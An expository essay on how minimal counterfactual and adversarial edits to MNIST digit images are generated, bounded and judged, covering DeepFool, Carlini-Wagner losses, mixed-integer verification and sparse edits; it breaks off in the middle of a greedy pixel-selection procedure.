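# Minimal counterfactual edits to handwritten digits: how they are generated and how their quality is judged

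## What a counterfactual digit is and what makes one good

A counterfactual digit is an image of a handwritten numeral altered just enough that an image classifier assigns it to a different class. For example, erasing the top of a handwritten 9's loop leaves a 4. A classifier that labelled the original image 9 should label the edited one 4, if it has learned anything like the human idea of these shapes. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023) introduces the idea with this example, and the paper's software generated much the same edit automatically. The edit helps explain the original classification by showing that the label 9 depended on the closed top.

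An edit can also change the classifier's answer without making the image look like a different digit. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on handwritten digits, took a 9 that it classified correctly, and searched for a nearby image that it would classify as a 7. The network gave the resulting image a very high probability of being a 7, but to a person it was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that edits like this are often barely visible and can look like random noise. Most work on counterfactual digits tries to produce small edits like the erased loop, and to measure whether it has succeeded.

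### Images, scores and boundaries

Most of the evidence comes from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers that researchers usually rescale to run from 0 (blank background) to 1 (full ink). An image is then a point in 784-dimensional space, and an edit moves it to another point.

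A digit classifier takes in the 784 numbers and returns ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the classifier exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of all ten exponentials. Suppose the 9 has a logit of 5, the 4 has a logit of 3 and the other eight digits have logits of 0. The probabilities are then about 84% for the 9, 11% for the 4 and 5% for the other eight digits combined.

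The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score, and the decision boundary is the set of images at which the two highest scores tie. An edit from 9 to 4 only has to move the image just past that boundary, where 4 may have the highest score but a probability below one half. Many algorithms therefore keep editing until the target digit reaches a chosen level of confidence.

### The smallest edit as an optimisation problem

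Write x for the original, x′ for the edited image, f for the classifier and t for the target class, the digit that the edit is meant to produce. The problem is then:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t, where t ≠ f(x).

Here d is some measure of distance between the two images, and every pixel of x′ must be between 0 and 1. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, state the problem in essentially this form, though most search algorithms fold the constraint into a single penalised loss.

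The idea of offering the solution as an explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper about automated decisions and European data protection law. In its main example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. She can use this without knowing how the network works inside, which may have millions of variables. Wachter and colleagues say an ideal explanation changes as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces this notion to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker.

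Freiesleben argues that a counterfactual edit should be as small as possible because any unnecessary change looks like a cause. If a lender's software reports that a rejected applicant would have succeeded with a higher salary and as a man, when the higher salary alone would have sufficed, she will conclude that her gender counted against her. Likewise, an edit that opens the loop of a 9 and also thickens its tail suggests, perhaps wrongly, that the tail mattered.

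A list of changed values explains a loan decision because a value such as income means something by itself. A single pixel means very little, as Browne and Swift stress, so the changed pixels of a digit explain something only if a person can see a shape in them. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals would need further research before anyone could rely on them for natural images, because small edits tend to land just outside the space of real images.

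The formula above fixes the target class in advance. Under Freiesleben's definition, the counterfactual is the closest image x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), whatever its new class, and there can be several if they tie. Fixing the target lets an experimenter ask why an image was classified as a 9 rather than a 4, whereas under Freiesleben's definition they look for the nearest image that would not be classified as a 9. That edit is the smallest of the nine minimal edits to particular classes, so it is never larger than the minimal edit to a digit the experimenter picked. Average edit sizes from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable.

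Size also depends on the choice of d. Four distances do most of the work, each of them a norm, meaning here a rule that turns the 784 pixel changes into one number. (L0 is a norm only by courtesy, but everyone calls it one.)

- L0 counts the pixels that change at all.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
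- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

Changing 4 pixels by 0.5 each gives an L0 of 4, an L1 of 2, an L2 of 1 and an L-infinity of 0.5. The table compares that edit with three others that have the same L2.

| Edit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 pixels by 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 pixels by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 784 pixels by 1/28 | 784 | 28 | 1 | 0.036 |

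Minimising L2 does not favour the first row over the last, although the first adds a full-strength dot to the image and the last shifts every pixel by less than 4% of its range. Hundreds of tiny changes can together change a logit by a large amount while adding very little to the L2 distance, which is one way the faint edits arise.

Wachter and colleagues preferred L1, which tends to leave most variables unchanged, and they divided each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the variable normally varies. This weighting does not work on MNIST because most pixels are blank in more than half of the images, so their median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero.

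### Six criteria

People judge a counterfactual by other criteria besides its size, which is its distance from the original under a stated norm. The most basic is validity, which requires the classifier to assign the edited image to the target class. A method's validity is the share of its outputs that meet this requirement.

Sparsity measures how few pixels an edit changes, regardless of how much each one changes. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists the number of altered features separately from distance in its catalogue of evaluation measures. Some authors want a different kind of sparsity, where each edit changes only one concept. For example, opening the loop of a 9 changes one concept, though it alters many pixels.

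Plausibility is how much the counterfactual resembles real images of the target class. In the formal definition that Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues give, a plausible 4 is a draw from the true distribution of 4s. Nobody has access to that distribution, only to samples from it, so every plausibility score is a stand-in. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, settle for less, and ask that the counterfactual lie close to at least one real example that the classifier gets right. (Their own examples are measurements of iris flowers.)

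Faithfulness has almost the same definition, but it replaces the true distribution of 4s with the distribution the classifier has learned. It therefore measures how well the edited image reflects what this particular network has learned about 4s. A faithful 4 will look strange if the network has learned something strange about them.

A counterfactual is robust if it stays valid when the edited image, the original or the classifier changes slightly. (A robust classifier, by contrast, is one whose answers survive small changes to its inputs.) *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) covers changes in the classifier, with an MNIST example in which a 9 has to become an 8 with high probability, and with little variation, across sampled versions of the model. Robustness to changes in the original is harder to judge. Ideally, two nearly identical 9s would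 receive nearly identical counterfactuals, but Laugel and colleagues point out that the closest boundary may differ between neighbouring originals. A measure of this similarity would also give a perfect score to an algorithm that returned the same image for every input.

Work on loans and medical decisions adds the criterion of actionability, meaning whether the person concerned could carry out the change. This criterion has no obvious meaning for a digit.

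### Why the criteria conflict

The clearest conflict is between size and robustness. The smallest possible edit stops at the decision boundary, where the top two scores are nearly equal, so a little noise or a slightly retrained network can undo the change in class. A more robust edit has to go past the boundary, which means changing the original digit more.

Size also conflicts with plausibility. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) does no editing and instead uses the nearest training example with a different label as its counterfactual. On digits, this would always return a real handwritten example, such as a 4 for an original 9, so the result would be plausible. But the 4 will usually differ from the 9 in slant, stroke width and position too, which makes it hard to pick out the one difference that mattered. Validity is not certain either, since the label comes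 from the dataset and the classifier may assign a different one.

A counterfactual can also be plausible without being faithful because its realism can come from a second network. Many methods use an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image to a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. If the autoencoder is trained well on digits, most codes in the well-covered part of the latent space, the space of all codes, decode to something digit-like. An algorithm can therefore vary the code instead of the pixels and stay among believable images. REVISE, the method that turned the 9 into a 4, works this way.

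In their experiment with the 9 and the 7, Altmeyer and colleagues compared REVISE with two methods that edit pixels directly. One penalised only distance and produced the near-copy of the 9 described earlier. The other changed pixels greedily to make the classifier confident, and its result looked like an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer although a person would not. (Researchers disagree about what separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals. Freiesleben uses misclassification as the criterion, while *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses imperceptibility.) The REVISE image looked much more plausible than either. All three images were valid with very high probability, so validity could not be used to rank them.

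The better-looking 7 also doesn't establish which image best explains the classifier, because the autoencoder helped produce it. The autoencoder's effect can be large. In the example with the 9 and the 4, Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem gave REVISE a weaker autoencoder while keeping the same classifier and original image, and the result was not even valid.

Freiesleben imagines a postal service that inspects counterfactuals for its digit classifier, notices that the lower-left stroke separates a 6 from a 5, and might infer that the classifier already recognizes digits robustly. I think the service should hesitate to infer this from a counterfactual, even a convincing one.

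The images come from Van Looveren and Klaise, whose method uses prototypes of each class to make its counterfactuals realistic. The edits may therefore look sensible partly because of the method rather than the classifier that reads the digits.

Some criteria do not conflict. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a finding by Artelt and others that more plausible counterfactuals are typically also more robust.

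### The causal sense of the word

A separate line of research uses "counterfactual" for a different question, and often uses the same digits. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built a version of MNIST in which stroke thickness causes brightness, and then asked what a given digit would have looked like had its stroke been thicker. Their procedure has three steps:

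1. Abduction: infer from the image the incidental factors that produced it, such as its shape and whether it is unusually bright for its thickness.
2. Action: set the thickness to the new value.
3. Prediction: run the causal equations forward with the incidental factors unchanged.

Under their equations, a digit of thickness 2.5 with no individual variation in brightness has an intensity of about 160. Raising the thickness to 3.5 increases the intensity to about 232. A 9 remains a 9, and the counterfactual doesn't depend on a classifier's output.

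Because Pawlowski and colleagues had written the equations themselves, they could also compute the correct counterfactual image and compare each model's output with it. When they raised thickness by 2, the model with the right causal structure had a mean absolute error of 17.6, against 41.6 for a model that ignored thickness and brightness when generating the image. With counterfactual explanations, one can check that an edit is valid and measure how small it is, but there is no reference image of what the 4 should have been.

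Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, distinguish explanatory from causal counterfactuals by the direction of cause and effect. A classifier's prediction is always an effect of the image, whereas the true label may be one of the image's causes, since a writer's intention to write a 9 shapes the pixels. The questions "What if the classifier had answered 4?" and "What if the writer had meant a 4?" can therefore have different answers. The second also involves changing the digit, so a changed digit alone does not make a counterfactual explanatory. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), for instance, includes causal interventions on the digit class. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that their explanations need no knowledge of the causal structure of the world.

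### Why researchers use digits

Digits are attractive mainly because people already know what the right edit looks like. Someone asked to turn a 9 into a 4 with an eraser will erase the top. Few other image tasks give readers such a firm expectation to compare an algorithm's output with. Digits also take little computation, since 784 pixels is a small space for image classification, and Freiesleben adds that the problem is unusually well studied.

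The same simplicity limits what the results can show. An MNIST image holds one centred digit on a blank background, with no colour, texture or clutter. An autoencoder can learn such images fairly easily, which favours any method that relies on one, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that such a method would work on photographs. Classifying these digits also affects nobody, so they cannot test whether a counterfactual helps a person contest a decision or act on it. The eraser test doesn't transfer to images such as chest X-rays either. Few people could say in advance what the smallest change from a healthy X-ray to a diseased one should look like, so a bad edit might pass unnoticed.

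## Finding the smallest edit and proving that it is the smallest

The smallest edit is easiest to find for a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant. The difference between two such logits is another weighted sum. If the classifier reads the original as a 9 and the target is a 4, the 9's lead over the 4 is

g(x) = w · x + b,

where w is a list of 784 weights, b is a constant, and w · x means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. The boundary between the two digits is where g is zero. (The other eight digits can wait.)

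An edit δ changes the lead by w · δ, so it reaches the boundary when w · δ = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · δ is never larger in absolute value than ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, where the double bars mean the L2 norm, and the two are equal only if δ is a multiple of w. Every edit that reaches the boundary therefore has an L2 size of at least |g(x)| / ‖w‖, and only one edit is exactly that small:

δ = −g(x) w / ‖w‖².

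Suppose that every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and that the score for 9 leads by 1.4. Then ‖w‖² is 784 × 0.0025 = 1.96, so ‖w‖ is 1.4 and the smallest edit has an L2 size of 1.4 / 1.4 = 1. This edit changes each pixel by 1.4 × 0.05 / 1.96, or about 0.036, which is about nine of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. It adds ink where the weight is negative and removes ink where the weight is positive.

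Turning 28 well-chosen pixels fully on or off would also change the lead by 28 × 0.05 = 1.4, and a person would see the difference, perhaps as a stroke. But the L2 size of that edit is √28 ≈ 5.3, so an algorithm that minimises L2 will never return it.

### Why the smallest edit looks like noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalise the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score of an image with n pixels changes by ε × m × n. The change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. If the image had four times as many pixels and the weights were the same size, the toy edit would need to change each pixel by only 0.009.

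This explains why the edit is faint. It looks like noise for a different reason, which is that δ is just a scaled copy of w. If the weights formed the shape of the top of a 9's loop, the smallest edit would be a faint erasure of that loop. Goodfellow and colleagues looked at the weights of a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The pattern of positive and negative weights did not look to a person as if it had anything to do with 3s or 7s, yet shifting every pixel by 0.25 against that pattern raised the error to 99%. (A shift of 0.25 in every pixel has an L2 size of up to 7, so the experiment is good evidence about the look of the pattern and poor evidence about how small an edit can be.)

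Random noise is much less effective than a deliberate edit. A random edit of L2 size 1 typically changes the toy classifier's lead by about 0.05, because the effects of most of its pixel changes cancel out. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Deliberate edits of about 0.06 per pixel made two small networks misclassify every training image, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network.

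Those networks were not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear argument applies to other networks. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks behave linearly enough for the argument to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces that a network's output passes through as the image changes. The original and the adversarial image lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the target's logit rose almost in a straight line between an original and its adversarial counterpart, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The toy classifier is a fair guide to why small edits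 work, but its formula won't give the exact minimum for a network.

### Repeating the linear step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the linear formula repeatedly. Their algorithm looks for the nearest image in any other class, and works as follows:

1. At the current image, compute the original class's lead over each of the other nine classes, and the gradient of each lead, meaning the list of 784 slopes that say how the lead responds to each pixel.
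2. Treat each gradient as the w of a linear classifier. The lead divided by the gradient's L2 norm then estimates the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Pick the class with the shortest estimated distance and apply the linear formula to it.
4. Stop if the classifier's answer has changed. Otherwise, go back to the first step with the edited image.

The steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the total edit by 2% at the end.

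In a made-up example with one direction of movement, the 9's lead after moving a distance s is 1.4 − 1.8s + 0.4s², which falls to zero at s = 1. The slope at the original is −1.8, so the first step goes to s = 1.4 / 1.8, or about 0.78. The lead there is still 0.24 and the slope is −1.18, so the second step goes to 0.98. The third step lands within a thousandth of the boundary.

Now suppose the lead is 1.4 − s − 0.4s². This also falls to zero at s = 1, but the slope at the original is −1, so the first step goes to s = 1.4. The class has changed there, so the algorithm stops with an edit 40% larger than necessary. Searching back along the same line would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the first gradient pointed towards the wrong part of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their method is greedy and may miss the optimum.

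The method is fast. In tests it usually needed fewer than three rounds, and it took 110 milliseconds per image on a LeNet-type MNIST network (an early convolutional design). The older method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds and found edits about a quarter larger.

### One loss with two terms

DeepFool chooses the new class itself. To turn a 9 into a 4 in particular, most researchers combine the two aims, a small edit and the right answer, into a single quantity and minimise that. The versions differ in which term carries the weight and in how they measure the classifier's answer:

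- Szegedy and colleagues minimise c × ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), where the loss is the one used to train classifiers and is low when the network is confident in the target t.
- Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖² + c × max(highest other logit − target logit, 0).
- Wachter and colleagues minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the output they want from the model.

The weight, c or λ, has to be found by trial. For the toy classifier, when an edit of size s falls short of the boundary, Carlini and Wagner's quantity is s² + c × (1.4 − 1.4s), which is smallest at s = 0.7c. With c = 1, the search stops at s = 0.7, and the classifier still labels the image a 9. When c reaches about 1.43, the search stops at s = 1, the smallest edit that reaches the boundary. Increasing c further doesn't change the result.

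With the squared term of Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, the search stops at s = 1.96λ / (1 + 1.96λ) if the wanted output is a lead of zero and the distance is squared L2 (they preferred a weighted L1). That is 0.66 for λ = 1, 0.95 for λ = 10 and 0.995 for λ = 100, so the edit gets closer to the boundary as λ grows but never reaches it. They therefore raise λ step by step until the output is close enough. Because a search on a network can get stuck in a local minimum, they also start from several random images and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

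On a real network, a large weight c makes the edits bigger than they need to be. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1, the search rarely produced the target class. Above 1, it always did, but the early steps moved the image towards that class without keeping it close to the original. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that worked. The result was within 5% of the best over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Their main comparison used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per edit.

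The choice of measure for the classifier's answer mattered even more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven measures on 1,000 MNIST cases, and the best edits were about three times smaller than the worst. One measure penalised target probabilities below one half. Near the original, the target's probability is almost zero and hardly responds to any pixel, so c had to average about a million to start the search. As soon as the probability began to rise, the same c was far too large. This measure succeeded for only 55% of randomly chosen targets. The difference between logits succeeded every time, because it changes more steadily and one value of c can work for the whole search.

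### Keeping the pixels in range

The linear formula can produce impossible images. Most of an MNIST image is blank, and a blank pixel cannot lose ink. If this blocks half of the changes in the toy example, the other 392 pixels have to change twice as much, by 0.071 each, and the L2 size rises from 1 to 1.41. DeepFool's published steps do not prevent impossible pixel values, so some of its edits may be smaller than any edit that produces a valid image.

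Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The first resets any pixel outside that range to 0 or 1 after each step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The second resets pixels only when passing the image to the classifier, but a pixel that has drifted far out of range then has no gradient to bring it back. The third writes each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always stays in range, and searches over v. They chose the third for their L2 method, though the first did about as well with the best measure. Its edits averaged 3.41 for random targets, against 3.47 for the third.

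Image files also store grey levels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo an edit that only just crosses the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore round first and, if the target class is lost, adjust single pixels until it returns. The same problem occurs in a cruder form in tabular data. In a law-school example, the first search by Wachter and colleagues gave students fractional and even negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1.

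### How small the edits turn out to be

The published average edit sizes for MNIST use different units. Szegedy and colleagues report the root mean square change per pixel, which is multiplied by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), to get the L2 size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the size of each edit by the L2 norm of the image, which is about 9 for a typical digit. The table converts both to L2 sizes. Its last row comes from *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020), which ran Carlini and Wagner's method on 1,000 test digits.

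| Source | Classifier | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Three linear classifiers | 1.7, 2.8 and 3.9 |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Two sigmoid networks | 1.6 and 1.8 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Fully connected network | About 1.0 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | LeNet | About 1.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Convolutional network, easiest target | 1.94 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Same network, random target | 3.47 |
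| Carlini and Wagner | Same network, hardest target | 6.03 |
| *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* | Undefended network | 0.96 |

The edit sizes in the table depend on the target and the network as well as the method, so they don't simply record improvements in algorithms. Carlini and Wagner's three rows use the same network and method, but their edit sizes differ threefold depending on the choice of target. Szegedy and colleagues got their largest average, 3.9, from a linear classifier that they had deliberately weakened with a heavy penalty on its weights, and that misread 20% of test digits. Methods can be ranked only by comparing them on the same network. On LeNet, DeepFool's edits averaged 20% of the image's norm and Szegedy's 25%. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues needed 100%, although it was designed for speed and for a different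 norm.

The 2020 run also shows that real minimal edits are concentrated on some pixels far more than the toy classifier's edit is. An edit of size 0.96 spread evenly over the image would change each pixel by about 0.034, but the largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.27.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes Carlini and Wagner's 2016 method as more powerful than the one-step method and often a stronger benchmark, though it requires more computation. None of these searches can show that a smaller edit does not exist, because each result is only an upper bound on the minimum, and a proof also needs a lower bound.

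### Proving a minimum

Many classifiers use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs is linear wherever no unit switches between on and off. In principle, one could find the smallest edit for each on-off pattern and take the smallest of these. But with 200 units that can switch, there are 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰, to check.

A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, represents all these patterns without listing them. Suppose that z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, which one can work out from the allowed pixel values. The output y of the unit then obeys four inequalities, with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

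- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u × a
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

When l = −2, u = 3 and z = 1.2, setting a = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 1.2, which is impossible. So a must be 1, and the second and fourth inequalities force y to be 1.2. With the same bounds and z = −0.5, setting a = 1 would require y to be at least 0 and at most −0.5, so a must be 0, and y is 0. The inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. The full problem also includes the network's weighted sums, the pixel limits and the condition that the target's logit is at least as high as every other. The solver minimises the distance subject to all these constraints. L1 and L-infinity distances keep everything linear, while L2 makes the objective quadratic and the problem usually harder to solve.

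The solver gets its lower bound by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy, but a unit with z = 1.2 can now output anything from 1.2 to 1.92. The looser network can still produce every output the real one can, so its smallest edit is no larger than the true minimum. The solver then splits the problem in two, with a = 0 in one branch and a = 1 in the other, and recomputes the bound for each. It discards any branch whose bound is larger than the smallest edit found so far and keeps splitting the rest. When no remaining branch could contain a smaller edit, the smallest one found is the proven minimum.

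Tighter values of l and u make this much faster. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the loosened unit could output at most 1.275 instead of 1.92, so the lower bound starts closer to the true value. If l and u have the same sign, the unit cannot switch, so it needs no a.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017) used a related method to measure how much larger than the minimum the edits found by ordinary searches are. They started with an edit that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found on a small MNIST network, then repeatedly used a verifier, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network, to check whether a smaller edit existed. Where the verifier finished, the attack's edits were on average about 12% larger than the minimum under L-infinity and about 6% larger under L1. I find this reassuring about careful gradient searches, but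 it comes from a handful of digits and a network small enough to check.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the encoding above with better bounds, and could verify some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, they determined for every test image whether an edit that changed no pixel by more than 0.1 could change the answer. They found such an edit for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest.

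The number of ReLUs in a network gives little indication of how many can switch on or off during the search. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel and training aimed at robustness, most units stay either on or off for every allowed edit. The smallest edit that turns a 9 into an awkward target may be much larger, and more units can switch as the search widens. Proving that no edit within a small limit changes the classification can therefore be feasible on a network where finding the exact minimum for each of the nine targets is not.

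In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude in general-purpose solvers since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and hardware combined. They still call scalability an important challenge because many of the problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. When an exact answer can't be computed in practice, they suggest testing heuristics on smaller cases where the optimum is known, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues did.

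Some exact methods prove a different kind of minimality. VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the classifier's answer could change if that pixel, and those already set aside as irrelevant, varied by up to a fixed amount. If the answer could not change, the pixel is set aside too. If it could, the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the image the verifier found is a counterfactual, though not necessarily the closest one.

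Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, reduced MNIST to black and white and wrote the classifier as a logical formula. A solver then listed sets of pixels that change the classifier's answer when flipped, where flipping only part of the set would not. This condition is weaker than being the smallest edit, because a set of 30 pixels can meet it even if a separate set of five would also work.

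For a classifier that separates 5s from everything else, the solver listed an average of 99,174 edits per image that meet the weaker standard. Of the five digits reported, 8s had the lowest average, at 4,846. Some images had more than 600,000 edits. Boumazouza and colleagues concede that no user could make sense of so many.

The guarantee also applied only to the random forest that the formula described, a set of simple decision trees trained to imitate the network on about 200 images similar to the original. The forests were 93% to 99% accurate on average, so an edit that is provably minimal for the forest may not even be valid for the network.

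### Whether the smallest edit explains anything

A solver may prove that an edit is the smallest possible even when the edit is only a faint haze over an unmistakable 9. It is unclear whether such an edit explains why the classifier labeled the original image a 9.

Wachter and colleagues are often quoted for the view that the smallest edit that changes the class counts as an explanation. DeepFool defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the classification, and Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, likewise define a counterfactual explanation as the minimal edit that changes the class, with no condition on how the result looks. They call the size of that edit "explanatory strength".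 On this view, the haze is a good explanation.

The mathematics supports part of the claim. In the toy example, edits made with Wachter and colleagues' squared loss approach DeepFool's as λ grows. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) proves similar results for several pairs of methods, with conditions under which the two coincide and limits on how far apart they can be otherwise. So one cannot tell an attack from an explanation by looking at the optimisation problem.

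But Wachter and colleagues make a narrower claim than the quotation suggests. They say that the two problems are the same under the right choice of distance, and criticize the standard work on adversarial examples for not using an appropriate one. They add that it is at least as important for the result to come from a possible world as for it to be close. The haze does not come from a possible world if no writer would ever produce it.

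For Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but it need not be the closest such image, because an attacker only needs it to be close enough. The image with the haze is the closest one that the classifier labels a 4, and that label is wrong, so the image can be both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example. This clarifies the terms but does not help anyone understand the classifier.

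A serious argument for keeping the haze is that it shows a small change in the pixels that would have made the classifier answer 4. For the toy classifier, it also shows nearly the whole rule for telling 9s from 4s, because the edit is a scaled copy of the weights. An engineer checking for weaknesses should want to see that the classifier responds to a faint pattern across the entire image, which a realistic 4 with its loop erased would hide.

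The same example shows why the smallest edit is a poor explanation. A person could see the classifier's complete rule as a picture and still be unable to say why the image was a 9. Browne and Swift require the changed pixels to mean something to a person, which rules this edit out. The edit explains even less about a deep network, since it reflects the weights only near one image. Being the smallest also doesn't make the edit uniquely informative, because another norm would pick out a different one.

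Another objection is that the edited image may not be a realistic character. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) measured how far Carlini and Wagner's edits move an image from the set of realistic characters. It used synthetic letters, for which that set was known exactly, and handwritten characters, for which it had to be approximated. In both cases, the edited images fell outside the set. Laugel and colleagues, who want a counterfactual to lie close to a real example, would reject such images because no data supports the classifier's answer there. I think this is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much from the haze about how the classifier recognizes ordinary 9s and 4s, but not to doubt that the classifier would respond to the haze as described.

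The distinction between noise and meaning is also less sharp than this dispute suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that oversized edits can change which digit a person sees. To illustrate this, they took a 1 that DeepFool had edited so that the classifier labeled it a 7, and multiplied the edit by increasingly large factors. If they are right, some minimal edits contain the shape of the new digit but are too faint for a person to notice it. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, and if a classifier's weights look like noise, strengthening the edit would not reveal a digit.

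Requiring the edited image to be plausible, however, makes it harder to prove that an edit is the smallest. The condition that the classifier outputs 4 translates into a few inequalities that a solver can handle exactly. The condition that the image looks like a 4 can be expressed this way only with a second model of what 4s look like, and the proof then depends on how accurate that model is.

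## Changing as few pixels as possible

For the toy classifier, the smallest edit under L2 changes all 784 pixels slightly, but changing only 28 pixels by a full unit also brings the image to the boundary between 9 and 4. Fewer pixels would not be enough, because changing one pixel reduces the 9's lead of 1.4 by at most 0.05.

The smallest edit and the sparsest edit therefore produce different images. The sparsest edit is also not unique, since any 28 pixels that can change by a full unit in the needed direction will work, whether they are scattered across the image or side by side in a stroke.

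### Why the search is hard

For a linear classifier, sorting the pixels is enough to find the sparsest edit. The method ranks each pixel by the size of its weight multiplied by how far its value can move in the needed direction, then changes pixels from the top of the ranking until the original class loses its lead.

In a network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. A unit may switch on only when two neighbouring pixels are both dark, so neither has any effect alone. Being sure of the sparsest edit therefore requires comparing sets of pixels, and there are about 2 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 28 pixels out of 784. Gradients don't help directly, because the number of changed pixels is flat almost everywhere. Shrinking the change to a pixel from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't affect the count, which drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero*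 that finding the minimum L0 edit is NP-hard.

A partial solution is to start from a counterfactual produced by another method and restore some of the changed pixels. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes an algorithm that restores one changed feature at a time, checks whether the class still differs from the original, and repeats the process from each edit for which it does. But an edit of 118 pixels contains about 3 × 10³⁵ smaller edits, and the algorithm cannot find a sparser edit that uses pixels the starting counterfactual left unchanged.

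### Picking pixels greedily

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, avoid comparing large sets by choosing two pixels at a time:

1. For every pair of pixels, use the gradients to estimate how the target's score, and the total score of the other nine digits, would change if both pixels gained ink.
2. Discard any pair that would not raise the target's score and lower the total of the others. Of the remaining pairs, pick the one with the largest product of the rise and the fall.
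3. Set both pixels to full ink and remove them from the search.
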